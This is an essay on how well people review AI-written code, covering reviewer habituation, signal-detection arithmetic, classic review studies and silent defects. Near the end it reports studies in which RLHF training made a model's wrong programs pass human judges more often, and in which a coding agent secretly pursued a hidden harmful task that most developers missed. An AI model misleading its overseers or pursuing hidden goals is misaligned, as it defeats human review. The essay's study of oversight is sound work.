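This result is not due to a few very active people. Yu and colleagues compared each person's earlier and later reviews and found that 52% of people had become more approving and 28% less. The average rise is smaller in that comparison, from 30.1% to 36.8%, mainly because it compares two halves of the reviews instead of the two extremes.

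Approval of agents' pull requests rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, while approval of pull requests written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient towards everyone. The agents' pull requests had not become shorter either. Among reviewers who had worked with more than one agent, approval rose by similar amounts for Copilot, Devin and Codex, so an improvement in one agent is less likely to explain the trend.

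Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload is the best explanation, mainly because of how the reviewers' comments changed. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points left about half a comment less per review, while those whose approval rate hardly moved commented about as much as before. Yu and colleagues argue that if reviewers had only come to trust the agents for good reasons, they would have approved more but inspected just as closely.

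This argument is weaker than it looks, because the number of comments doesn't measure how carefully reviewers inspect the code. A reviewer who reads every line of a good change has nothing to write. Better code and lazier reviewing would each produce more approvals and fewer comments, with the largest drop in comments among the reviewers whose approval rose most. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their study has no measure of code quality. The code may have improved, since the makers of all four agents in the study updated them during 2025.

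You can't tell from an approval rate alone whether pull requests have improved or the reviewer has become more lenient. A reviewer with d′ = 2.17 might approve 27.9% of pull requests at first and 42.4% later. This could happen because the share that needs more work falls from 81% to 61% while the criterion stays at 0. The reviewer then wrongly approves 14% of the inadequate pull requests both before and after. The same rise could also happen if the share that needs more work stays at 70% while the criterion rises from −0.37 to 0.29, but then wrong approvals increase from 7% of the inadequate pull requests to 21%.

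Data on timing don't help much in choosing between them. The median wait between opening a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but that includes time when nobody was looking at it. Yu and colleagues also tried to separate a reviewer's experience from the calendar date, and found that experience predicted approval better than the date did. But experience grows as the date advances, and with ten or twenty reviews per person the two are very hard to separate.

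Most of the reviews in the data were comments without an approval or a request for changes, about 61% in the first decile and 52% in the last. One pull request can go through several such rounds. If agents needed fewer rounds to get a change right, or if reviewers learned to give them clearer instructions, that alone would raise the share of reviews that end in approval.

The comparison with human authors is better evidence, though not of habituation in particular. It shows that reviewers treated the two kinds of pull request more and more differently over time. They may have trusted the agents more. Developers may also have given agents the easy jobs and kept the difficult ones, which would raise approval for agents and lower it for people even if every reviewer stayed equally careful.

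Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, report what they describe as the opposite trend in GitHub data. The share of agents' merged pull requests that no human reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the share for human authors. Both findings can be true, since more people may be reviewing while each regular reviewer does less, and most of the fall came after Yu and colleagues' data end. But Agarwal and colleagues add that a reasonable change in method can reverse their results, such as whether the developer who set the agent to work counts as a reviewer.

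On balance, the study shows that people who regularly reviewed agents' work in 2025 became more willing to approve it and wrote less about it, but not that they missed more faults. Some habituation seems likely. Refusals by Anthropic's testers also fell, which fits habituation, but those testers had every reason to expect the next command to be harmless. Telling habituation from justified trust would require knowing how many faults there were, for example by planting them.

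### When agents improve

Whatever the mix of causes, better agents should lead reviewers to miss a larger share of the remaining faults. What matters to the people who use the software is the number that get through, which is

number of changes × prevalence × share of faults missed

The next table shows how an ideal reviewer with d′ = 2.17 would judge 10,000 changes from better and better agents, if a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

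| Prevalence of faults | Faults | Hit rate | Faults that get through | Sound changes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 98.8% | 25 | about 4,250 |
| 5% | 500 | 93.7% | 31 | about 2,480 |
| 1% | 100 | 78% | 22 | about 800 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 38% | 6 | about 68 |

As the agent's fault rate falls from 5%, fewer faults get through, but their number drops far more slowly than the number of faults made. An agent that goes from 1% to 0.1% makes a tenth as many faults, but more than a quarter as many reach users. As the rate falls from 20% to 5%, the number that get through rises. At 20%, this reviewer also sends back more than half of the sound changes, which hardly anyone would tolerate. With a better agent the reviewer can be less strict, because under the weights assumed here for each kind of error, the reduction in false alarms easily outweighs the six or seven extra misses.

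Real reviewers may fall short of this ideal, and if their hit rate drops far enough, an improvement in the agent can let more faults through. At 1% prevalence and a 78% hit rate, reviewers miss 22 faults per 10,000 changes. If prevalence halves to 0.5%, they miss fewer than 22 as long as their hit rate stays above 56%. The ideal reviewer's hit rate would still be 67%, but a complacent reviewer's could easily drop below 56%. If prevalence falls below 0.22%, there are fewer than 22 faults to miss, so fewer get through even if the reviewer stops reading altogether.

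In Wolfe and colleagues' laboratory study, participants missed a larger share of the targets when targets were rarer, but fewer targets in total. At 50% prevalence they missed 7% of the targets, or 350 in 10,000 pictures. At 1% they missed 30%, or 30 in 10,000 pictures. At the detection rates of Airport Scanner players, by contrast, an item that appears in 1% of bags would be missed 8 times in 10,000 bags, and one that appears in 0.15% of bags about 11 times. This comparison is only suggestive, because it is between different items rather than one item that became rarer.

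All of this assumes that the number of changes stays the same, but at the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests roughly tripled. If the agents there had halved their fault rate from 1% to 0.5% over the same period, the ideal reviewer in the table would let through 49 faults for every 22 it let through before. If the fault rate had instead fallen tenfold, the reviewer would let through about 18.

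The table's figures also hold only if the remaining faults are as easy to see as the old ones. If better agents mostly stop making obvious mistakes, d′ will fall along with prevalence, and more faults will get through than the table shows. Reviewers can respond to rarer faults by flagging more readily, but that does not help much when a fault looks like sound code.

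## Size, speed and order: what code review studies show

The ideal reviewer in the last table catches 78% of the faults when one change in a hundred is faulty. Programmers in code review experiments have usually caught a smaller share, even though the experimenters gave them far more faults to find. These experiments were done before AI wrote most code, so they give a baseline for human review at a human pace.

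### How much reviewers catch

The highest detection rates come from formal inspections, a method that Michael Fagan developed at IBM. Fagan (1976), in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, describes a team of about four people who study the material separately and then meet, where one of them explains every branch of the logic to the others. Fagan calculated the detection rate by dividing the number of errors that inspections found by all the errors present before inspection. At the insurer Aetna, inspections of the design and code of a 4,439-statement program found 38 errors per thousand statements. Later testing found another 8 per thousand and six months of use found none, so the inspections had caught 82%. In a systems programming project, the two inspections caught about two-thirds of the errors reported during development. Neither figure counts errors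 that nobody found, so the true rates may have been lower.

Today one person often reviews a change alone, on a screen. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (2019), Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli asked 50 people, 46 of them professionals, to review one small and two larger changes to an unfamiliar text editor. The changes contained 22 faults, most of them seeded. In *First Come First Served* (2022), Fregnan, Braz and colleagues asked 106 people, mostly software developers, to review five Java files of 44 to 63 lines with two seeded bugs.

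| Study | Who reviewed what | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Fagan, insurance program | Team of three to five, design and code | 82% |
| Fagan, systems software | Team, design and code | about 67% |
| Baum and colleagues, small change | One person, 31 lines | 59% |
| Baum and colleagues, larger changes | One person, 233 or 490 lines | 35% |
| Fregnan and colleagues | One person, five short files | 48% |

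Much of the gap between teams and lone reviewers may come simply from teams having more people. If four people each caught 35% of the faults, independently of the others, together they would catch 82% (1 − 0.65⁴), which matches Fagan's figure. But real people tend to miss the same hard faults, so the teams probably had other advantages too.

For systems code, Fagan gives rates of 125 lines an hour for preparation and 150 for the meeting. At those rates, each team member would spend nearly an hour in total on a 61-line pull request, the median size at the company studied by He and colleagues. In the study by Baum and colleagues, reviewers went through a 490-line change at an average of about 1,200 lines an hour.

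Detection rates also depend on the choice of faults. Fregnan and colleagues used a pilot study to check that their bugs were neither too easy nor too hard, so a detection rate near one half partly reflects the study's design. In the security experiments, the rate ranged from 3% to 68% depending on the vulnerability and the instructions. A rate of about half is a reasonable guess for a lone reviewer and a moderately hard fault, but not for all human review.

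### What review mostly finds

Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, compared what people at Microsoft wanted from review with what they got. Finding defects was the most important reason for reviewing, but only a small proportion of the 570 review comments the researchers classified were about defects, and those mainly concerned small, low-level logic errors.

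Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014), in *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, studied the changes that authors made to their code during review rather than the comments they received, because a comment may lead to nothing. They classified more than 1,400 changes in two projects. About three-quarters made the code easier to maintain, for instance by improving a name or an explanatory comment, and one-quarter changed what the program did. Earlier work on industrial and student code had found the same ratio. The researchers had trouble finding projects to study, because of more than 30 that made some claim to review all their code, only two did.

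Given this ratio, a long list of review comments is weak evidence that anyone checked whether the program works. The ratio doesn't show that reviewers miss most bugs, though, because it leaves out the bugs they miss. If reviewers fix two bugs and six awkward names, the ratio is 75 to 25 whether the batch of changes contained two bugs or eight.

### Where the 200 to 400 line rule comes from

Programmers often hear that they should review no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time. The numbers come from SmartBear, which sells a code review tool. Over ten months ending in 2006, 50 developers at Cisco used the tool to review every change to a teleconferencing product, in about 2,500 reviews. SmartBear's founder stressed to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's that the developers were reviewing production code, not working in an academic setting, which is a strength. Conley was more wary in *Smart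 Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, because the study seemed a bit like a sales pitch.

In the study described in AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, reviewers logged each defect in the tool, and SmartBear calculated defect density by dividing the logged defects by the lines under review. Defect density fell sharply above 200 lines. SmartBear treated it as a measure of "review effectiveness" and concluded that 200 lines was a good limit and 400 the absolute maximum.

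Leaving false alarms aside, the density is the product of two quantities:

defects found per line = faults per line × hit rate

It can fall because reviewers miss more, or because there is less to find. Suppose a team reviews these three changes:

| Change | Lines | Faults | Found | Found per 1,000 lines | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fix | 100 | 5 | 4 | 40 | 80% |
| Large change, mostly renaming | 1,000 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 80% |
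| Large change, all new logic | 1,000 | 50 | 8 | 8 | 16% |

The two large changes have the same density, but the reviewers did well on one and badly on the other. SmartBear's summary doesn't include a count of missed defects, so readers can't tell which kind of large change the Cisco developers were reviewing.

SmartBear interpreted a low defect density in the opposite way elsewhere in the study. In about 15% of the reviews, the author had annotated the change for the reviewers beforehand, and the reviewers logged very few defects. SmartBear considered whether the notes had made the reviewers less careful, read 300 of the reviews, and concluded that the authors had found their own mistakes while writing the notes. That may be right, but SmartBear had to read the reviews to decide, and the summary describes no similar check of the large reviews.

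SmartBear's advice to stop after an hour is based on weaker reasoning. The company combined its limit of 400 lines with a top speed of 400 lines an hour. But at that speed or slower, 400 lines take at least an hour, so the two limits don't show that a review should end within an hour. SmartBear also appeals to a general belief that concentration drops after 60 to 90 minutes. Fagan saw inspection teams become less efficient after about two hours and recommended sessions no longer than that. At his rates for inspection meetings, a team could cover about 300 lines of systems code in two hours, or about 1,080 statements of a program like Aetna's, so a time limit doesn't translate into a single limit on lines.

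Baum and colleagues knew where the faults were, so they could measure directly what share of them reviewers caught. Their results support keeping changes small. One kind of fault, two arguments in the wrong order, appeared in the 31-line change and twice in the 490-line one. Reviewers caught it 76% of the time in the small change and 35% in the large one.

However, the experiment showed no sign of a boundary near 400 lines. Reviewers found 35% of the faults in the 233-line change and the same share in the 490-line change. The shorter change had more complicated logic, which may have cancelled the benefit of its length, and the experiment tested no changes between 31 and 233 lines long. SmartBear also suggests that anyone reading more than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all. Baum and colleagues' reviewers read the 490-line change faster than that and still found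 a third of its faults, though it contained a lot of moved code.

### The same bug in the first file and the last

Even in a change of moderate size, some files get more attention than others. Most review tools list files alphabetically, and Bacchelli (2022) reports that reviewers started with the top file in more than half of reviews.

Fregnan and colleagues examined whether a file's position in the list affects how many review comments it receives, using 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects. Only 26,685 (12%) had any review comment from a person. Files further down the list received fewer comments, with a rank correlation of −0.20. The pattern remained when the researchers controlled for the number of lines changed, the number of people commenting, and whether the file contained tests, and when they counted only comments on the first version of the code. However, the study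 counted comments rather than faults found, and the files at the top might have needed more discussion.

The experiment removed that doubt. Everyone reviewed the same five files, with one bug in the first and an unrelated bug in the last. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of two orders, renaming the two faulty files to swap their positions. They told nobody that the code contained bugs.

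One bug resembled the one in the refund rule. According to a comment, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 would get a 10% discount, but the code tested for levels above 2, so customers at level 2 got no discount. The other bug was a missing `break` statement in a list of shipping charges, which made the program continue from the UK charge to the default charge and apply both.

| Bug | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
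|---|---|---|
| Membership discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |
| Both together | 60 of 106 (57%) | 42 of 106 (40%) |

Fregnan and colleagues report the result for the discount bug as 64% lower odds. The probability fell from 61% to 36%, a relative drop of about two-fifths.

The difference for the missing `break` could be due to chance. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that this bug takes less thought because programmers can recognise the pattern without understanding the code, whereas for the discount bug they have to compare the code with the comment above it. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show that position matters for one bug and not the other. The true effect for the missing `break` could be anything from a fall of 28 percentage points to a rise of 10, which includes the 25-point fall for the discount bug.

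Position also explains only a minority of the misses. Of the people who had the discount bug in the first file, 39% missed it. Of the 50 who had it in the last file, 32 missed it, but about 20 would have missed it even at the first-file rate. When asked about the discount bug, 73% of participants said its place in the list had not influenced them.

The effect of file order on finished software is harder to judge. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 756,814 files from pull requests in 182 projects and checked whether the next pull request to change each file fixed a bug in it. It did for 56.7% of the files listed first and 61.5% of those listed thirtieth. But only pull requests with at least 30 files have a thirtieth file, so this comparison mixes the effect of position with that of pull request size. The method also counted any commit whose message contained a word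 such as "fix" or "error" as a bug fix. This probably overcounts, since reviewers are unlikely to have missed a bug in more than half of the files.

The rate was over 60% for pull requests with two or three files, 35% for those with ten, and over 59% for the largest. Reviewers are unlikely to be most attentive at exactly ten files, so something other than attention is probably affecting the measure.

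Rahman and colleagues found that the odds of any given file receiving a comment fell by about 8.7% with each additional file in the pull request. A file in a ten-file pull request therefore had about half the odds of one in a two-file pull request.

### Why later files get less attention

The evidence for tiredness as an explanation is mixed. Baum and colleagues' participants reviewed the two larger changes in random order. They caught the swapped arguments about as often when the 490-line change came second (36%) as when it came first (34%). But they found fewer faults overall in the second large review, an average of 3.0 compared with 3.7 in the first. They also spent less time on the second, 21 minutes instead of 30, so if they were tired, it may have made them stop sooner.

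Reviewers may also decide roughly how long a review deserves, and give the last file whatever time is left. In Fregnan and colleagues' experiment, the first file was on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1, a drop of 29%. Detection of the two bugs together fell by 30%. The close match may be a coincidence, and reviewers probably spent some of the extra time on the first file getting oriented. In Baum and colleagues' study, time was the strongest predictor of faults found, with about one more fault for every 15 extra minutes. But Fregnan and colleagues found no link between a person's total review time and finding either bug. If time is the explanation, how people divide their time in a short review may matter more than the total.

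A third possibility is that reviewers expect the important files to come first. They may sometimes be right in real projects, where test files tend to come late in the alphabet and, as Bacchelli notes, developers consider them less important. In the experiment, random assignment rules out any real difference in importance, but participants could still have followed a habit from work. But many reviewers don't seem to treat the list as a ranking. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025), cited by Rahman and colleagues, found that 44.6% of reviewers departed from alphabetical order, often to start with the largest diff or the tests.

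Fregnan and colleagues ruled out one other explanation, that people stop looking once they have found something. Participants who found one bug were no more or less likely to find the other. Of the remaining explanations, limited time fits the data best, but neither research team controlled how long people spent on each file. An experiment could control that time, give some reviewers a break before the last file, and tell others that the order is random.

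### Faults that span several places

Some faults are hard to find however long the reviewer looks at any one line. Baum and colleagues call a fault "delocalized" if finding it depends on combining knowledge of several parts of the code. The swapped arguments are an example, shown here in simplified form:

```diff
--- a/table_model.py
+++ b/table_model.py
+def column_moved(old_position, new_position):
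+    ...

--- a/table.py
+++ b/table.py
+    model.column_moved(event.new_position, event.old_position)
```

Each line looks fine on its own, but the function expects the old position first and the call supplies the new one first. A reviewer reading the second file has to remember the order from the first file or go back and check.

Remembering it takes working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while doing something else. After the reviews, 45 of the participants took a test in which they memorised letters while doing arithmetic. People with higher scores tended to find more of the six delocalized faults (rank correlation 0.24) but not more of the other 16 (−0.01). The relationship is weak, and the data suggest that a good working memory is necessary but not sufficient for finding many delocalized faults.

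Working memory may not explain why large changes are harder to review. If it did, the performance of reviewers with low working memory scores should have dropped more than that of others when they moved from the small change to the large ones, but Baum and colleagues found no reliable sign of that. They conclude that the reviewers may have been overloaded or may have made less effort. They also compared showing related parts of a change next to each other with showing them far apart. The median reviewer found 10.1 faults an hour with the better order and 7.0 with the worse one, but the means were much closer (9.9 and 9.1) and the difference could have been due to chance.

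The invoice code that divides a price by 100 after another function has switched to dollars is a delocalized fault, and so is the equals sign lost when an agent moves the refund rule to another file. The missing `break` and the discount bug are not, because everything the reviewer needs is within a few lines. People who missed the discount bug in the first file had the most time and little to remember, so the cause must often have been something other than time or memory. Some may have misread "> 2" as including 2, which would be a failure of perception. Others never compared the code with the comment. One participant admitted not reading the comment carefully enough.

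Fregnan and colleagues recorded which files were on the screen but not where people looked, so we can't tell how many misses were of each kind. Eye tracking would help distinguish them. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* describes two eye-tracking studies in which reviewers who spent too little time on a first read through the whole code took longer to find the defect. How reviewers divide their time may therefore matter even within a single file.

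### Whether review is for catching bugs

Given results like these, some programmers think teams expect the wrong thing from review. In *What Is Code Review For?*, Glyph Lefkowitz writes, "Code review is not for catching bugs." Lefkowitz starts from the limits of human perception, including inattentional blindness and fatigue, but also treats the 400-line figure as a limit on how long people can concentrate, which SmartBear did not measure.

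Glyph recommends automatic tests, security scanners and similar tools for any kind of error that a team needs to catch reliably. People should review code for other reasons: to notice which mistakes keep getting through and build a tool to stop them, to introduce new colleagues to the team's way of working, and to let those colleagues challenge it. An AI system is not a colleague in this sense, and Glyph argues that it doesn't learn from review comments as a person would. On this argument, teams cannot rely on review to inspect AI-written code and should strengthen their automatic checks instead.

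The main objection is that an automatic check catches only what somebody thought to check. The faulty refund rule passes the tests for days 10 and 45, so the fault will remain until someone reads the line or a customer complains. When an agent writes the code, the reviewer may be the first person to read it and is often the only one, whereas a colleague would have thought about their own code before the review. Review also loses most of its social benefits when the author is an agent, so finding faults becomes a larger part of the reason to do it. Many developers have always thought that was the purpose of review. A senior tester told Bacchelli and Bird that code reviews "are a great source of bugs" and sometimes a cheaper way to find them than testing.

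Glyph's own proposal depends on people noticing bugs, because a team adds a new test only after someone has seen the error it should catch. An unreliable reviewer is good enough if the error recurs. Someone who notices half of all errors of a certain kind has about a 6% chance of missing four in a row. Once the team has a test for that error, it no longer needs the reviewer to catch it.

A test written afterwards comes too late to prevent the damage from an error that happens once, such as a liability cap that loses a zero or a delete command that matches too many backups. A team would be unwise to count on a reviewer to catch such an error, but if it passes the existing tests, the reviewer may be the only person with a chance to stop it.

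## Plausible faults: when the reviewer looks and still approves

Most of the causes so far assume that a reviewer who saw the faulty code would recognise the fault. For example, anyone who knows the shop's thirty-day promise and sees that `<=` has become `<` can work out what went wrong. With other faults, a reviewer can look carefully and still approve the change because the code seems a sensible way to do the job.

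Researchers in medical imaging use eye tracking to distinguish three kinds of error. In a scanning error, the viewer's eyes never land on the target. In a recognition error, they land on it too briefly. In a decision error, the viewer looks for long enough but judges wrongly. *What Do People See in a Twenty-Second Glimpse of Bivariate Vector Field Visualizations?* (2019) applies this scheme to scientific charts. Its researchers expected few decision errors because they thought people would correctly judge whatever they had looked at, but this expectation was wrong.

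### The case that AI-written faults look right

In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis (2026) argues that reviewers find AI-written faults harder to spot than human ones. People make mistakes in many ways, and a reviewer who thinks differently from the author can often spot them. A language model builds code from likely continuations of what came before, so its code looks plausible even when it is wrong.

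Spinellis adds that nothing forces the reviewer to understand the code. Programmers who write a change themselves have to understand the surrounding program to make progress, but a reviewer can approve an agent's change as soon as the tests pass, mistakenly believing they understand it. Psychologists call a related error the illusion of explanatory depth. People think they know how devices such as sewing machines and can openers work until someone asks them to explain.

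An experimenter could test the claim about plausibility by collecting faulty and sound changes made by people and by AI for the same tasks, hiding who made each change, and comparing how well reviewers tell faulty changes from sound ones (their sensitivity, d′) when the author is a person and when it is an AI. The available evidence is less direct.

*On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015) examined human-written bugs in ten Java projects. Buggy code tended to be less predictable to a statistical language model, and became more predictable once programmers fixed it. Inspecting the least predictable lines first found bugs about as efficiently as some standard bug-finding tools. If AI systems write predictable code, their bugs may lack this warning sign. But the study doesn't show that human reviewers notice the sign, and many human bugs lack it too.

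AI systems also make different kinds of mistakes than people do. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) ran automatic checkers over human and AI-written programs. In Python, problems with how parts of a program connect made up more than 56% of the findings in human code, a much larger share than in AI code. The checkers found more defects in Qwen's Python than in people's, but fewer in ChatGPT's and DeepSeek's. These results don't show which faults a human reviewer would find harder to see.

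An older experiment suggests that training can make a model's faults harder to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) rewarded a small coding model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, as a stand-in for human approval. Ten students then had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. They approved 29.6% of the wrong programs the model wrote before this training and 47.9% of those it wrote afterwards, although they spent slightly longer on the later ones.

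However, the trained model's faulty programs were harder to read, not better-looking, so the students relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. The size of the effect is also in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training had truncated roughly a third of the programming problems and limited the length of answers, which may have encouraged dense code. When they corrected similar flaws in one of the original paper's reading-comprehension experiments, the model became more accurate instead of just more persuasive. They did not rerun the programming experiment or the human evaluations.

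### Seventy-one silent defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake and colleagues tested how people handle faults that look fine, but did not compare them with human-written faults. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills completed six short tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one that visibly failed the automatic checks, and one with a silent defect, which is a fault that passes the automatic tests shown to the reviewer.

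The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run their own examples, question the agent and reopen the task description. After the first round, they saw how their three solutions had performed.

They resolved 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. One task had no usable outcome.

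One of the tasks was to total a member's charges. The agent's code treated a refund like a cancellation and ignored it, when it should have subtracted it. In simplified form:

```python
for entry in entries:
    if entry.status == "approved":
        total += entry.amount
    elif entry.status in ("refunded", "cancelled"):
        continue
```

The code is tidy and mentions all three kinds of entry. Most tests that come to mind give the right answer:

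| Test | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| A $50 charge | $50 | $50 |
| A $50 charge and a cancelled $20 charge | $50 | $50 |
| A $50 charge and a $50 refund | $0 | $50 |

Only the last test exposes the fault. Nine of the 12 people who had this silent defect resolved it, but only one of 12 resolved the timetable fault, in which `<=` merges back-to-back classes. A test exposes that fault only if it includes a class that starts at exactly the minute another ends.

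Dissanayake and colleagues traced what people did before handing in each solution. The 43 unresolved defects break down as follows:

| How far the checking got | Unresolved defects |
|---|---|
| Only the compulsory automatic checks | 6 |
| General checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| A check aimed at a requirement of the task, but not the faulty one | 5 |
| Evidence of the fault, which the participant did not recognise | 5 |
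| The participant recognised the fault but did not fix it | 4 |

Almost everyone did some checking, so laziness doesn't explain most of the misses. The outcome depended on whether the check could expose the fault. Participants checked against the task's requirements and produced evidence revealing the defect in 35 cases, and they resolved 26 of those. They resolved only two of the other 36 defects.

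This breakdown records only what participants did, so it doesn't show how many misses were perceptual. A participant who studied the faulty line and judged it sound counts the same as one who never read it, and the 29 cases in the top two rows could include either. The five people who had the evidence in front of them may have misread the output or not understood it. Only the last four cases are clearly not failures to notice.

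The participants wore eye-tracking glasses, but the analysis covered general gaze patterns over a whole task, such as how often their eyes came to rest. These patterns did not reliably distinguish resolved defects from missed ones. Sorting the misses into scanning, recognition and decision errors would require knowing how long each person looked at the faulty line.

Programming skill seems to have mattered, which suggests that a lack of understanding was part of the problem. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

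Participants did better in the second round, though they didn't check more often. They went beyond the compulsory checks in about 92% of tasks in the first round and 91% in the second. But the share in which they produced revealing evidence rose from 42% to 57%, and the share in which they recognised the fault rose from 31% to 54%. Some participants suspected a trap after seeing their first results. They had also had practice, and the study can't separate the effects of suspicion and practice. It also doesn't report how often people "corrected" sound code, so part of the gain may have been accompanied by more false alarms.

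### Confidence and time

Participants rated their confidence that each solution met all the requirements. In 34 of the 43 unresolved cases (79%), they gave it 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 for resolved defects and 4.12 for missed ones. In the second round it was 4.22 and 3.94, even though participants had seen their earlier results. Asking reviewers whether they are sure would therefore reveal very little about whether they have missed a defect.

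Asking reviewers how thoroughly they checked the agent's work may be more useful. Participants rated their thoroughness at 4.14 on average when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. Among the 16 people who caught one defect and missed the other, the rating was 0.93 points higher for the one they caught. But people used the scale differently, so a tool would have to compare each rating with that reviewer's usual rating.

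People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. They must have spent some of the extra time repairing the code after finding the fault, so the gap overstates how much longer they looked for it. Tasks that took longer also did not always have higher catch rates. The timetable task took 8.7 minutes on average and one person in 12 caught the fault, while the billing task took 6.1 minutes and nine in 12 caught it.

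### After a visible failure

When the agent's code failed the automatic checks, participants saw a comment describing what was wrong. Dissanayake and colleagues wanted to know whether this made people more careful with the next task.

Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The researchers suggest that a failure renews people's attention and a single success lets it lapse again.

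The 11 tasks came from only six people, so this is weak evidence. Even if the tasks were independent, the true catch rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 41%. The explanation also doesn't quite fit the numbers. Participants caught 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in their round. If the effect of a failure simply wore off, the six people should have returned to roughly that rate and caught about four of the 11. They caught one, which needs some other explanation, such as chance or the abilities of those six people.

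Across the whole experiment, participants caught about 40% of silent defects, whether these came before or after the visible failure in the same round. The comparison is imperfect because everyone in the second round had already seen a failure in the first. Still, a reviewer who has just caught an agent in an obvious mistake can't count on noticing the next subtle one.

### Judging a single line

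Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, removed most of the searching from the review task. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true at some point in a program and raises an error if it is not. The researchers gave 86 Python programmers a series of short functions, each with a description of its purpose and one AI-written assertion about its result. Participants assumed the function was correct and judged whether the assertion was correct.

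One function checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The AI-generated assertion for it is faulty because it compares only numbers that differ from each other. If a list contains 2.0 twice, the function correctly returns true, but the assertion skips that pair and raises an error. The restriction was presumably meant to prevent comparing an entry with itself, but it excludes all equal entries. Fewer than one in five participants who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong.

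Overall, participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones. If rejecting an assertion counts as flagging it, the hit rate is 0.49 and the false alarm rate is 0.26. That gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.6 and a criterion (c) of 0.33. The reviewer in the original worked example told good from bad far better, with a d′ of 2.17.

This study is the best evidence here that misses are not mainly perceptual. Participants had little to search and no earlier version to remember, and faults were common. They averaged more than two minutes per question, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check. Some people may still have skipped part of a line, but most misses were probably failures to work out what the line did.

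Participants' confidence again did not indicate whether they were right, averaging about 4 out of 5 whether or not the assertion was correct and whether or not they judged it correctly. Participants spent 123 seconds on the incorrect assertions they caught and 97 seconds on those they accepted.

Ten other programmers thought aloud while doing five of the tasks. In 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion to be wrong, they had tried an input that would make it fail. When they relied at least partly on intuition, their answer was wrong in 7 of 12 cases. Finding an input that exposes an error takes the same skill as thinking of the $50 refund in the billing task.

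Plain-language explanations of the assertions did not make the judgments more accurate. When an explanation left out one of the assertion's conditions, people were more confident than with no explanation and less accurate than with a complete one.

### Complex code and AI labels

If reviewers miss faults partly because they don't understand the code, they should miss more as the code gets more complicated. *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 385 developers. Each reviewed a change that included a proposed revision, which they could accept or reject. The code was either simple or complex, and a label attributed the revision to a person or an AI system.

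Reviewers accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. They may not have understood the code, or they may have missed the fault because complex code has more places to check. Uncertainty may also have made them more lenient, but then we would expect them to have accepted more of the correct revisions too.

The label had no statistically supported effect and didn't clearly change the effect of complexity, though a small effect remains possible. The experiment doesn't test Spinellis's claim about plausibility, because a label changes what reviewers believe about the code, not how it looks. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study, likewise put AI labels on human-written code.

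Reviewers say they judge AI-authored and human-authored changes differently. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners, 65% of whom said they initially trust AI-authored pull requests less than human-authored ones. If they still had doubts after a review, 44% said they would block an AI-authored pull request, and 19% said they would block a human-authored one. For AI-authored changes, 55% said that reasoning through critical cases themselves was sufficient evidence for approval, compared with 29% for human-authored changes.

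That standard is sensible because thinking through critical cases separated success from failure in the billing task. But people may do this less often than they say, or choose the wrong cases. In *Coding With "Enemy"* (2026), most of the more than 100 developers who worked with a coding agent did not notice that it was pursuing a hidden harmful task.

### What better attention could prevent

We can roughly estimate how many misses better attention could prevent by comparing how often people missed a fault with and without a prompt to look harder. In the experiments by Braz and colleagues, the prompt was a warning about a vulnerability or an instruction to focus on security. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, it was seeing the results of the first round.

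| Fault | Missed without the prompt | Missed with the prompt | Reduction in misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 35% | 19% | 46% |
| Unchecked quantity | 79% | 68% | 13% |
| Password in the log | 97% | 54% | 45% |
| Use of MD5 | 79% | 39% | 50% |
| Silent defects in Python tasks | 72% | 49% | 33% |

Prompts prevented at most about half of the misses. The figures are rough, because a prompt can also make people search longer or flag more readily, and none of these prompts indicated where to look.

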